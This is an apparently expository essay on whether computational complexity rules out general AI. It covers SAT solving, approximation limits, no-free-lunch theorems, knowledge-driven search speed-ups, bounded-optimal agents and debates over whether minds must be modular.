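Modern programs for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, routinely handle practical instances with hundreds of thousands of variables. Most use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The program sets one variable, works out which others must then be true or false, and repeats this until it has met every condition or reached a contradiction. After a contradiction, it finds the combination of choices that caused the problem, adds a condition that forbids that combination, and goes back to an earlier choice. Each added condition can rule out an enormous number of settings that the program would otherwise have tried.

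In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to answer an open question in mathematics, whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. They can't, because even the numbers up to 7,825 can't be coloured this way. Those numbers have about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings, far beyond Lloyd's limit. The researchers split the question into roughly a million parts, and the solvers then ruled out every colouring in about two days on 800 processor cores.

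The same kind of solver can fail on questions that are obvious to a person. Anyone can see by counting that if 51 pigeons occupy 50 holes, some hole must contain at least two. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that when this fact is written as a SAT problem, the shortest proof using CDCL's inference rule grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A plain CDCL solver therefore takes exponential time.

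Instances chosen at random can also be easy or hard. Random 3-SAT formulas with far fewer than about 4.27 conditions per variable almost always have a solution, which is usually easy to find, while those with far more almost never have one. Formulas close to that ratio are the hardest for most solvers. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, because a code that was hard to break only in the worst case would protect almost nobody.

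So worst-case bounds, whether good or bad, are weak evidence about the problems people actually meet. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm that refuted ETH will never beat CDCL in practice, although CDCL has no comparable guarantee. Fortnow also thinks that, apart from breaking codes, few real-world problems remain that would require P = NP. That is an informal judgement, but it fits the record of SAT solvers better than the claim that NP-complete problems are hopeless.

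### When an approximate answer is enough

People can often settle for a good answer instead of the best one. Suppose a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. But the robot can put all the blocks on the table and then build the new stacks, which takes at most two moves per block. If it leaves correctly placed blocks alone, its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest, because every misplaced block must move at least once.

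For some problems, even approximation is hard beyond a certain point. If each condition in a 3-SAT formula involves three different variables, setting every variable by a coin toss meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because each condition fails for only one of the eight combinations of its variables' values. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas where some setting meets every condition, so no polynomial-time method can do it if P and NP differ.

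In October 2026, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture extended such limits to many more problems. One such problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. It uses semidefinite programming, which solves an easier geometric version of the problem and then converts the result. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for a range of optimisation problems, the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is NP-hard.

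These limits also concern guarantees for every instance. A program can often achieve more than 87.8 per cent of the maximum when dividing a particular network, and its users may not need a guarantee that it always will.

### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, used complexity theory to argue that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by learning from data. They concluded that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

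1. A string of bits can represent any situation a person might be in, and in each situation some behaviours count as human-like.
2. An engineer can collect error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method.
3. The engineer succeeds if the method finds a program, within some limit on length, that behaves in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance.
4. To be feasible, the method must do this in polynomial time.
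5. A theorem by Shuichi Hirahara (2022) implies that a related problem is NP-hard. Given examples and a limit on length, the problem is to tell whether some program within the limit fits the examples perfectly or no such program does noticeably better than chance.
6. A method that met the conditions in 3 and 4 would solve that problem too. One could run it and test the resulting program on new examples.
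7. Every problem in NP would then have a fast method that uses randomness, which most experts think is false.

Several of these assumptions make the engineer's task easier than it would be in practice. Real data contains errors, and people would expect a human-like system to do much better than chance.

The weak point is step 6. Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. Hirahara's theorem is about methods that must cope with examples from any source, including sources built to conceal the answer to a hard problem. The engineer's method only has to work on examples from one source, human behaviour, so it could succeed there and still fail on Hirahara's examples.

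Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour has the structure that makes learning hard. They would also have to account for the inductive biases of the actual learning system, because a system whose assumptions suit the data may learn quickly.

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing because van Rooij and colleagues' argument would also imply that learning to read handwritten digits is infeasible. One could replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for handwritten digits" in every premise without changing the reasoning, yet small neural networks learn to read digits in minutes. The argument therefore doesn't prove that learning human-like cognition is infeasible, though it may still be hard.

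The refutation of ETH does not affect their theorem, which assumes only that some NP problems have no fast randomised method. But a problem with no polynomial-time method need not take astronomically long at practical sizes. For example, n^(log₂ n) grows faster than any polynomial, but at n = 100, that many steps would take only about five and a half hours at a billion steps a second.

Goldfeder and colleagues also call generality intractable, but for a different reason. They argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero. This is true if every task gets an equal share. But Levin's search gives each of infinitely many programs a fixed share of its time by making the shares unequal. A general AI could likewise spend most of its energy on the tasks people set, and very little on the rest.

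## Why knowledge of a domain saves time

Step 5 of the argument is that knowledge of a domain cuts the time it takes to solve a problem. AI researchers learned this early, when they tried to write one program that could solve every kind of problem.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They intended it as a universal problem-solving machine, according to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is an early account of it.

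GPS used a strategy called means–ends analysis. It compared the current state with its goal, picked out a difference, and searched for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation didn't apply yet, GPS set a subgoal of changing the current state until it did.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* traces the program's work on a small logic problem. GPS had to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using a fixed list of rewriting rules:

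1. R was on the wrong side. GPS swapped the two sides of the "and", which gave "(if not P then Q) and R".
2. The left part had an "if" where the target has an "or". GPS considered one rule, but using it would have required a change no easier than the one it was already working on, so it dropped that rule.
3. GPS tried another rule, which turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". This gave "(P or Q) and R".
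4. P and Q were in the wrong order. GPS swapped them and had the target.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) used the same strategy for every problem, but people had to supply the rules, the kinds of difference to look for, and a table showing which rules reduced which differences. GPS therefore depended on some knowledge of each domain from the start.

GPS could in principle solve any problem that someone could express in a suitable logical form. It solved small puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but larger problems had too many possible sequences of rules for it to search. If ten rules apply at every step and the solution takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. If means–ends analysis narrows the choice to two rules at each step, only about a million remain. But with two rules per step and a solution that takes 60 steps, there are still about 10¹⁸ sequences, and a computer that tried a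 billion every second would need more than 36 years to try them all.

In 1969 Newell concluded that methods lose power as they gain generality. Each extra condition a method assumes is one more thing it can exploit. For example, to find a name in an unordered list of a million, you have to check about half a million names on average. If the list is alphabetical, you can start in the middle and rule out half of the remaining names with each check, so 20 checks are enough. The second method is far more powerful, but it fails on a shuffled list.

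### The no-free-lunch theorem

Newell reached his conclusion by generalising from experience. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a related theorem about searching a finite number of places, each with a hidden value. A search method uses the values it has found so far to choose where to look next, and never looks in the same place twice. If every possible assignment of values to places is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, point out that a method that climbs towards higher values will then find the maximum no sooner than one that heads downhill.

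A case with three places, A, B and C, is small enough to list in full. Each place holds a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1. Method 1 checks A, then B, then C. Method 2 checks C first. If C holds a 0, it checks A and then B. If C holds a 1, it checks B and then A.

| Values at A, B, C | Method 1 finds | Looks until first 1 | Method 2 finds | Looks until first 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none found | 0, 0, 0 | none found |
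| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Each method finds every possible sequence of values exactly once. In the seven cases that contain a 1, both methods need 11 looks in total. Reacting to what it finds doesn't help Method 2, because whatever it has found so far, the next place holds a 1 in half of the remaining cases.

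Knowing something about the values changes the result. If C always holds a 1, only four of the eight cases are possible. Method 2 then always succeeds at its first look, while method 1 needs 1.75 looks on average.

The theorem can hold even when some assignments are more likely than others. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint showed that it holds exactly when any two assignments with the same values in a different order are equally likely. In the example, the three cases with a single 1 must be equally likely, but they can be more or less likely than the case with three 1s.

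The same counting argument applies to learning from examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, so a learner that treats all these functions as equally likely has learned nothing about 0.

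Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because we must still assume that new problems will resemble old ones. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a model of evolution. Each creature computes some function from birth, and only creatures that give the right answer each day survive. If the first generation contains every function equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if the first generation contains some functions more often than others.

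### Whether one bias can serve many domains

But the problems people face are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Almost all strings of random bits lack any pattern that would allow a shorter description, and at most one in about 500,000 has a description 20 bits shorter. Real data usually does have such patterns, which is why files can be compressed.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that data from different domains also shares much of its structure, so a single bias towards simple patterns can help with many of them. They tested this with convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column.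 Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special connection, yet the networks still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues could explain nearly all of this success by the networks' bias towards simple solutions.

Language models showed a similar bias. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that need longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models, whose settings were random, were far more likely to produce repetitive sequences than irregular ones.

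Goldblum and colleagues also argue that choosing a model for each problem needs less human judgement than people think. Suppose a program tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picks the best. That model's error rate on new examples of the same kind has a more than 99 per cent chance of being within 3.4 percentage points of its rate in the test. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models.

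The experiments are good evidence that one bias can be useful in many domains, but that bias is still an assumption about the world. They also don't show that a general bias is as good as a specialised one. A convolutional network can predict airline delays well and still do worse than a model designed by someone who understands airports.

Everitt and colleagues found that a bias towards simplicity helps much less with search. They used a universal prior, which halves a function's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, much as AIXI does with environments. Some search methods do better than others under this prior, but for every method, the expected number of places it must check to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the total number of places.

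A function can be simple to describe and still hard to search. Suppose one place out of a million holds a 1 and all the others hold 0. Describing this function takes about 20 bits for the location of the 1, plus a short fixed part. But each 0 a searcher finds rules out only one place, so finding the 1 takes about 500,000 looks on average. A combination lock poses the same kind of problem. Under the universal prior, functions like this keep a fixed share of the total weight however many places there are. Everitt and colleagues stress that this share may be tiny, so their result allows large differences between methods on problems of practical size.

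The case for a universal bias is stronger for prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff's method, which gives more weight to predictions from shorter programs, as the baseline for judging other learners. They agree with much of what Goldblum and colleagues say but ask what "simple" means, because the length of a description depends on the language. For example, the title *Hamlet* is enough to specify the whole play to anyone who has a copy. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to all the information a learner can already look up.

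A rival predictor can provably beat this version of Solomonoff's method only to the extent that the rival's code contains extra information about the data. If the code contains 100 bits of such information, the rival's total advantage is at most about 100 bits, however long the sequence is. One bit is the loss from predicting a coin toss. No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, so the theorem only sets a standard for practical learners. It also shows that a specialised predictor's advantage comes from information about the domain that the general predictor lacks.

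### What the theorem implies about general AI

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that an AI with unlimited scope is not feasible. The theorem does rule out a system that beats blind search on average across all possible functions, but nobody needs one, because almost all of those functions have no pattern.

The theorem doesn't show that specialised systems are better than general ones. If all functions are equally likely, a specialised system does no better than any other. It has an advantage only on problems that fit its assumptions, and a general system could make the same assumptions when it recognises such a problem. Storing knowledge of many domains and choosing between them takes memory and computing time. The theorem measures neither, because it compares methods only by how many possible solutions they test.

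Universal search is only a constant factor slower than the best program on every checkable problem, but this does not break the theorem, because the constant can be very large. If a single 1 is hidden at random among a million places, the program that prints the right place is at least about 20 bits long. Universal search therefore takes about 2²⁰ times as long as that program, which is no better than looking in every place.

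### Each shared bit halves the search

Achille and Soatto calculate how much of this factor past experience can remove. Their theorem is

log₂(greatest possible speed-up) = I(h : D)

where h is the solution to the new problem and D is the data from past problems. I(h : D) is the information they share, meaning the number of bits by which the data shortens the shortest description of the solution. The proof is short. If a solution has l bits, the search takes 2ˡ times as long as running it. If the data shortens its description by s bits, the factor falls to 2ˡ⁻ˢ, so the search is 2ˢ times faster.

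The earlier example had a 100-bit solver that needs a million steps and a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. Shared information reduces the search time as follows:

| Bits shared with past data | Bits left to find | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 billion years |
| 10 | 90 | 39 million years |
| 40 | 60 | 13 days |
| 60 | 40 | 1.1 seconds |
| 100 | 0 | a trillionth of a second |

The information can come from training, from documents a model looks up, or from a hint in the user's question. Achille and Soatto point out that a ten-bit hint, which may be only a few words, makes the search about a thousand times faster. Schmidhuber's OOPS program gained roughly the same speedup on the Towers of Hanoi from its earlier tasks.

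Much of the time saved can come from reusing parts of old solutions, as Solomonoff proposed in 1985. For example, if many successful programs contain the fast Fourier transform, a standard way to split a signal into frequencies, a system can give the transform a short name.

A real model may gain much less than the theorem's maximum, because it may not learn what the data and the solution have in common. Training can even slow the search. If it makes the right solution 1,024 times less likely, the search takes 1,024 times as long. Knowledge of the wrong domain can cause this, just as the alphabetical method fails on a shuffled list.

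The possible saving also depends on how much there is to learn. If a 60-bit program can generate all of a system's tasks, no amount of past data can save more than about 60 bits. Human writing seems to have no such limit. Achille and Soatto cite evidence that the information shared by two neighbouring passages of text grows roughly as the 0.8th power of their length, so doubling the length of both multiplies the shared information by about 1.7. A problem solver therefore has more to gain from experience in a complicated world than in a simple one, even though the simple one would be easier to predict.

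### When brute force replaces learning

The theorem also explains Achille and Soatto's warning about brute-force "savants". If a system is rewarded only for correct answers, no matter how long they take, learning does not increase its reward. In chess, for example, searching every line of play would eventually find the best move without any training.

The table shows that a system needs less knowledge when it has more time. A system that must answer within about a second needs 60 bits of knowledge. With 13 days, it needs 40 bits, and with 40 billion years, none. Achille and Soatto predict that as models get larger and have more time for each problem, the knowledge they use will first grow and then shrink, even though their scores stay perfect. They recommend rewarding speed as well as accuracy during training.

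This is a prediction about extreme cases, and Achille and Soatto don't measure it in real models. Brute force can replace knowledge only if the undiscovered part of the solution is short. A thousand times more computing power makes up for about ten bits of missing knowledge, so it hardly helps a system that is missing 500 bits.

### Short programs that predict almost anything

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a theorem that seems to show that powerful learners must contain a great deal of knowledge. The theorem is about programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any program that can learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long, even with unlimited time and data.

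The proof uses the sequence mentioned earlier, in which each term is the opposite of the predictor's prediction. The program that generates it is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, this sequence could be described in fewer than n bits, so the predictor would have to learn it, which it can't.

Legg also showed that this matters little for sequences that arise in practice. A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences, such as a million random digits repeated forever. One short predictor can learn every sequence that can be computed reasonably fast, meaning that some program reaches the n-th digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then checks the programs in a fixed order and predicts the next digit of the first one whose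 output matches the digits so far. Only sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute require a long predictor.

So a predictor doesn't need built-in knowledge if it has enough time. But after 50 digits, Legg's short predictor needs about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to predict the next one, which would take the computer from the earlier example 160,000 years. A predictor that starts with a good guess about the pattern avoids most of that work.

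### The best program for a given machine

Knowledge can also make a system slower if it takes too long to use. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define the best program in a way that includes this cost. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine has a higher expected score in the same environment:

best program = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)

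Here M is the machine, E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected score, including the effects of any delay. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with a program that eventually answers its original question correctly. Such a chess program chooses the right move but "may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so".

In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points. If the deadline is 4 seconds, the first procedure is best because only it finishes in time. With 6 seconds the second is best, and with 8 seconds the third. On a machine twice as fast, the third procedure takes 3.5 seconds and is best even with a 4-second deadline. So choosing the best program requires knowing both the machine and the task.

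Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, but the time between letters varies. In their simulation, the machine could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate but might not finish in time. The best program therefore runs several networks in turn, from fastest to slowest, and uses the answer of the most accurate one that has finished when the next letter arrives. If none has finished, it rejects the letter.

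At about six letters a minute, the best sequence scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as letters arrived less regularly. This was a simulation with an assumed relation between speed and accuracy, so the 7 per cent may not carry over to a real sorting office. But it shows how knowing when letters tend to arrive can improve the results without better knowledge of handwriting.

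A best program always exists for a machine with limited memory, but finding it can be very hard. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess on that computer, but nobody knows which.

### Knowledge without separate modules

As step 5 claims, domain knowledge saves time on problems that require search, provided the knowledge fits the problem and takes little time to use. In universal search, each useful bit of information halves the time. People don't have to supply this knowledge by hand, and Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that systems that learn it usually, in the long run, outperform those that are given it.

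But none of these results requires a system to keep its knowledge of each domain in a separate part. In Achille and Soatto's theorem, 60 shared bits save the same time whether they are in a library of routines, in the user's question, or spread across the weights of one large network. Goldblum and colleagues point out that one type of network, the transformer, now handles many tasks that once had their own specialised programs. Even the mail sorter's networks all do the same job and differ only in speed and accuracy.

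Achille and Soatto expect the demand for speed to favour dedicated parts. A language model that can compute a Fourier transform may still need thousands of tokens to do so, while a separate tool or a specialised circuit inside the model could do it in a single step. This saves running time after the search is over, so the argument is separate from their theorem. But the system needs room for each new part and has to choose the right one.

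## What a specialised module is, and whether a mind must have them

Step 6 of the argument is that a practical general AI will contain, build or call specialised modules. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a module. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, starts from the everyday sense of an "isolable functional sub-component". In a modular hi-fi, for example, you can buy the tape deck without the CD player. That sense is too loose for step 6. The step is about saving time and other resources, and a part can be separate without saving any.

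### Inputs, information and savings

To recognise a specialised module, you need to know its inputs, what information it can access while it works, and what it saves compared with giving the same problems to the rest of the system.

*In Defense of Massive Modularity* (Sperber, 2001) distinguishes what a module takes in from what it may consult. A module that recognises spoken words, for example, takes in speech sounds and consults a mental dictionary. It saves effort by not searching everything the listener knows about cooking or history.

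A module can be narrow without being limited to one subject. Sperber imagines a device that takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p then q" and produces the belief q. It works on beliefs about food, numbers or people, but it makes only this one kind of inference and uses no other information. Even if the person has good evidence that q is false, the device still produces q, whereas a more sophisticated one would re-examine p.

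Knowledge is not a module, because it does nothing until some mechanism uses it. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor illustrates the difference with short-term memory. According to a paper by George Miller, people can repeat about seven unfamiliar items after hearing them once. This limit comes from the memory mechanism, not from people knowing a rule that tells them to forget the eighth item. In a large neural network, knowledge of a subject may be spread over so many of the weights that no separate part handles it.

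A system can have a learned skill with or without a module for it, and you often can't tell which from its answers alone. Fodor describes two machines that add whole numbers. One does it in a single step by measuring voltages in a circuit, and the other goes through a series of simpler operations. They give the same answers and can run the same programs, so you would have to look inside or time them to tell them apart.

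A module also doesn't need its own hardware. It can be a specialised machine, like a pocket calculator, or a specialised program on a general-purpose machine, like a word processor. Samuels (1998) draws this contrast in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*.

An outside tool can do the same work as a module, and the only difference is where one draws the boundary of the system. A separate model can work alone, but it becomes a module when a larger system passes it one class of problems. Here is how the definition applies to four examples:

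| Candidate | Takes in | May consult | Saves | Is it a module? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Numbers and operations | Its own circuits | Minutes of work on paper | A tool for its owner, but a module of the owner and calculator together |
| Fusiform face area of the brain | Visual information | Not known exactly | Probably time | Possibly, but not for faces alone |
| Chess engine | Chess positions | The rules, stored openings and a way of scoring positions | Years of calculation by hand | Yes, if it is part of a larger system |
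| Fine-tuned language model | Any text | Everything in its weights | Sometimes nothing | Only in some systems |

The fusiform face area is a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but are otherwise normal, which suggests that a separate part of the brain handles face recognition. But the region is also active when people look at cars and birds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). It may handle a wider class of problems, such as telling similar things apart, or several modules may share it, as two programs can share a chip.

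Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as contracts. If the fine-tuned model is as large as the original, each token takes the same amount of computation, so it saves resources only if it needs shorter instructions, fewer tokens or fewer attempts. It can still answer questions about other subjects, such as cooking. It becomes a module for contracts when a larger system sends it contracts and it handles them using fewer resources.

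### Fodor's account of modules

Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* started the modern debate about modules in the mind. It lists nine features that modules tend to have, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use its current input and its own database, but nothing else the person knows. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) describes such a module as "a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database".

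The blink reflex has this limitation. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain the friend would never hurt you. Vision seems to have it too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after you have measured them.

Fodor thinks it is useful that an animal's hopes and expectations don't change what it perceives, because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." Perception has to be fast, and it has to show the animal what is there.

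Perception may not be completely isolated from knowledge. In one experiment, people heard a sentence in which a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". When the sentence ended with "axle", they heard "wheel", and when it ended with "orange", they heard "peel". Meaning seems to have affected what they heard. Fodor's standard reply to such cases is that knowledge may have changed people's judgement afterwards, not the perception itself. He also claims only that perception is modular "to some interesting extent".

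Fodor didn't think reasoning is modular. A chess player's move depends on whether the player wants to win, what the opponent is likely to expect, and much else. Deciding what to believe is even more open-ended, because a fact from any subject might be relevant. In Fodor's example, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if someone can find the connection. A belief's plausibility also depends on how well it fits with everything else the person believes. A module that could consult only its own database couldn't take any of this into account.

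Carruthers objects that Fodor treats individual thought as if it were science, which is the work of many people. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers far less than a scientific community does. This is a fair point about everyday decisions, but it doesn't show that there are facts people can never draw on when they reason. The objection also applies less to AI, because people want a general AI to do science.

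### The argument that the whole mind must be modular

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went much further than Fodor. They compared the mind to a confederation of "hundreds or thousands" of dedicated computers, which recognise faces, detect cheats, judge other people's intentions and so on. Philosophers call this view massive modularity, and Sperber and Carruthers have both defended versions of it. One of the main arguments for it is about feasibility:

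1. The mind works by computation.
2. Its computations must be feasible with the time and energy people have.
3. A search that may consult everything a person knows is not feasible.
4. So each mental process can consult only a little of what the person knows.
5. So the mind consists largely or entirely of modules.

Fodor accepts the first premise, at least as the best theory available. The second is hard to deny, because people do think. The dispute is mostly about the other three.

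**Premise 3.** In support of this premise, Cosmides and Tooby argue that a system without any knowledge of a domain "must evaluate all alternatives it can define", and that these alternatives multiply exponentially as problems get more complex. Carruthers makes a similar claim about any process that must consider all of a person's beliefs. For example, using a truth table to check whether even 100 beliefs are consistent would take far too long.

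But this explosion comes from trying combinations of beliefs, not from consulting all of them. Reading through a million beliefs once takes only a million steps. Some language models use all their weights for every token. One with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations per token, which modern chips can do in a fraction of a second. All its stored knowledge can affect each token without causing an explosion in computation.

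Carruthers wrote that networks with widely distributed knowledge had succeeded mostly at pattern recognition, and that nearly everyone in AI assumed modularity. Neither is still true. Training may create specialised parts inside these networks, but their designers didn't have to separate the knowledge of each domain to make them run.

**Premise 4.** Even if consulting everything were infeasible, most of a person's knowledge wouldn't have to be off limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Samuels's 2005 objection that a system can look up any item without searching through all of them. For example, you can find a name in an alphabetical list without reading the whole list.

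Rules of thumb, or heuristics, can also keep a search short. Suppose you have to guess which of two cities is larger. If you have heard of only one, you could choose that one. If you have heard of both, you could consider one clue at a time, such as whether each has a major airport, and stop at the first clue that favours one city. The clues might come from anything you remember, but you use only a few of them.

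Carruthers imagines a simple module for deciding how to act, which uses a stopping rule to limit its search. It starts with the strongest desire, P, and searches for beliefs of the form "if Q, then P". If the animal can do Q now, it does Q. Otherwise the module searches for ways of bringing Q about, and so on. After a fixed number of stages, it stops and moves to the next desire. If each search finds ten possibilities, a module that stops after three stages considers only 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possibilities.

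Carruthers counts this as a module because it can make only a few kinds of inference, although it can take in beliefs about any subject. But the search is short because the number of stages is limited, and a general reasoner could have the same limit.

Restricting what a process may consult doesn't guarantee that the process will be fast, either. A module that has access only to the constraints on a school timetable might still have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider if there are 100 yes-or-no choices. These examples support the philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson's 2023 argument that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for feasible computation.

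Carruthers doesn't require a module to be as isolated as Fodor does. His modules can use some information from elsewhere in the mind, but not all of it. This makes modular reasoning more plausible, but it weakens the final inference, that a mind that uses little information at a time must be made of modules. A single general reasoner that can hold only a few facts in mind at once also uses little information at a time, and it isn't a collection of modules.

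### A general mechanism with a library

Samuels offers an alternative, the Library Model of Cognition, in which perception may be modular but reasoning depends on general mechanisms that draw on specialised bodies of knowledge. The General Problem Solver worked in a similar way.

The Library Model also answers two other arguments from Cosmides and Tooby. One is that what counts as a mistake differs between domains, so no general standard of success could teach an animal both whom to help and what to eat. The other is that nobody could learn some useful rules in a single lifetime. For example, evolution tends to favour helping a relative when

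C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how closely they are related. For a full sibling r is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. These costs and benefits are changes in the chance of reproducing, which no individual can observe directly.

Samuels replies that people could be born with such knowledge and still apply it with a general mechanism. He thinks Cosmides and Tooby confuse two meanings of "general". A mechanism can be general because it isn't dedicated to one domain, or because it also has no knowledge of any domain. Their arguments work only against mechanisms without such knowledge.

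The two theories are hard to tell apart by experiment. In one test, Sally puts a marble somewhere and leaves, and Anne moves it. The person taking the test has to say where Sally will look. Samuels cites findings that autistic adolescents and adults often struggled with such questions even with IQs in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, usually answered correctly despite average IQs in the 50s and 60s.

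An impaired or intact body of knowledge would explain these results as well as a module that handles other people's beliefs would. People with Williams syndrome also fail harder tests about other people's minds, and both theories can explain this.

So a mind doesn't have to be modular to be feasible, though modules might still be worth having for their speed. Someone or something also has to find a good set of modules. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that massive modularity only moves the infeasible search from the mind to evolution. The same is true of theories that rely on a toolbox of heuristics. In AI, the search would have to happen during training or be done by the designers.

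### Which module gets the problem

Fodor raised another objection to massive modularity in 2000. If every part of a mind handles only one domain, something has to send each problem to the right part. Whatever does the sending must deal with problems from every domain, so it can't be a narrow module. Putting a narrow router in front of the modules doesn't help, because something would then have to decide which problems go to that router.

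In 2005 the psychologist H. Clark Barrett compared modules to enzymes, which float among many molecules and react only with those that fit them. Perception could put its results in a shared workspace, where each module would take whatever matches its template. With 1,000 modules and 100 new items a second, this would require 100,000 matching tests a second, which is feasible if each test is simple.

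Sperber suggests that modules could compete for limited resources, so that no central part of the mind has to compare explanations. For example, you see that the street is wet and would normally conclude that it has rained. But today is the first of the month, when the council washes the street. If that fact is prominent enough in your mind, the process that uses it gets the resources, and you don't conclude that it has rained.

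These replies show that a modular mind doesn't need a general router, but they are less convincing when a problem's surface features are misleading. For example, a puzzle about two trains is an algebra problem, so a module that responds to trains wouldn't help. Recognising the algebra may be the hardest part. A system could try several modules and compare their answers, but that takes time and requires some way of judging them.

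Fodor's objection also allows for a mostly modular system with one part that isn't limited to any subject. That part could be a router that accepts problems from every domain but still has a single narrow job, like Sperber's device for drawing conclusions from "if" statements.

### Generality as the ability to build modules

In the 2014 discussion of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module". It wouldn't be generally intelligent by itself, but it could produce specialised modules for particular domains. People can learn chess, surgery or accounting with enough practice and instruction, though nobody is born with a module for any of them.

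Carruthers also thinks that many modules are learning systems, but each learns only one kind of thing. Desert ants have a system that works out the direction and distance of food from the nest, and children have one that acquires the local language. The commenter's module, by contrast, would have to produce skills in many unrelated domains.

The commenter thought that human skill acquisition is limited, because people may learn a new domain well only if they can translate it into a form their minds already handle, such as space or social relations. An AI with more of these built-in forms might then learn skills that people can't. The commenter called this a hunch, but it would fit Chollet's examples of how uneven human learning is.

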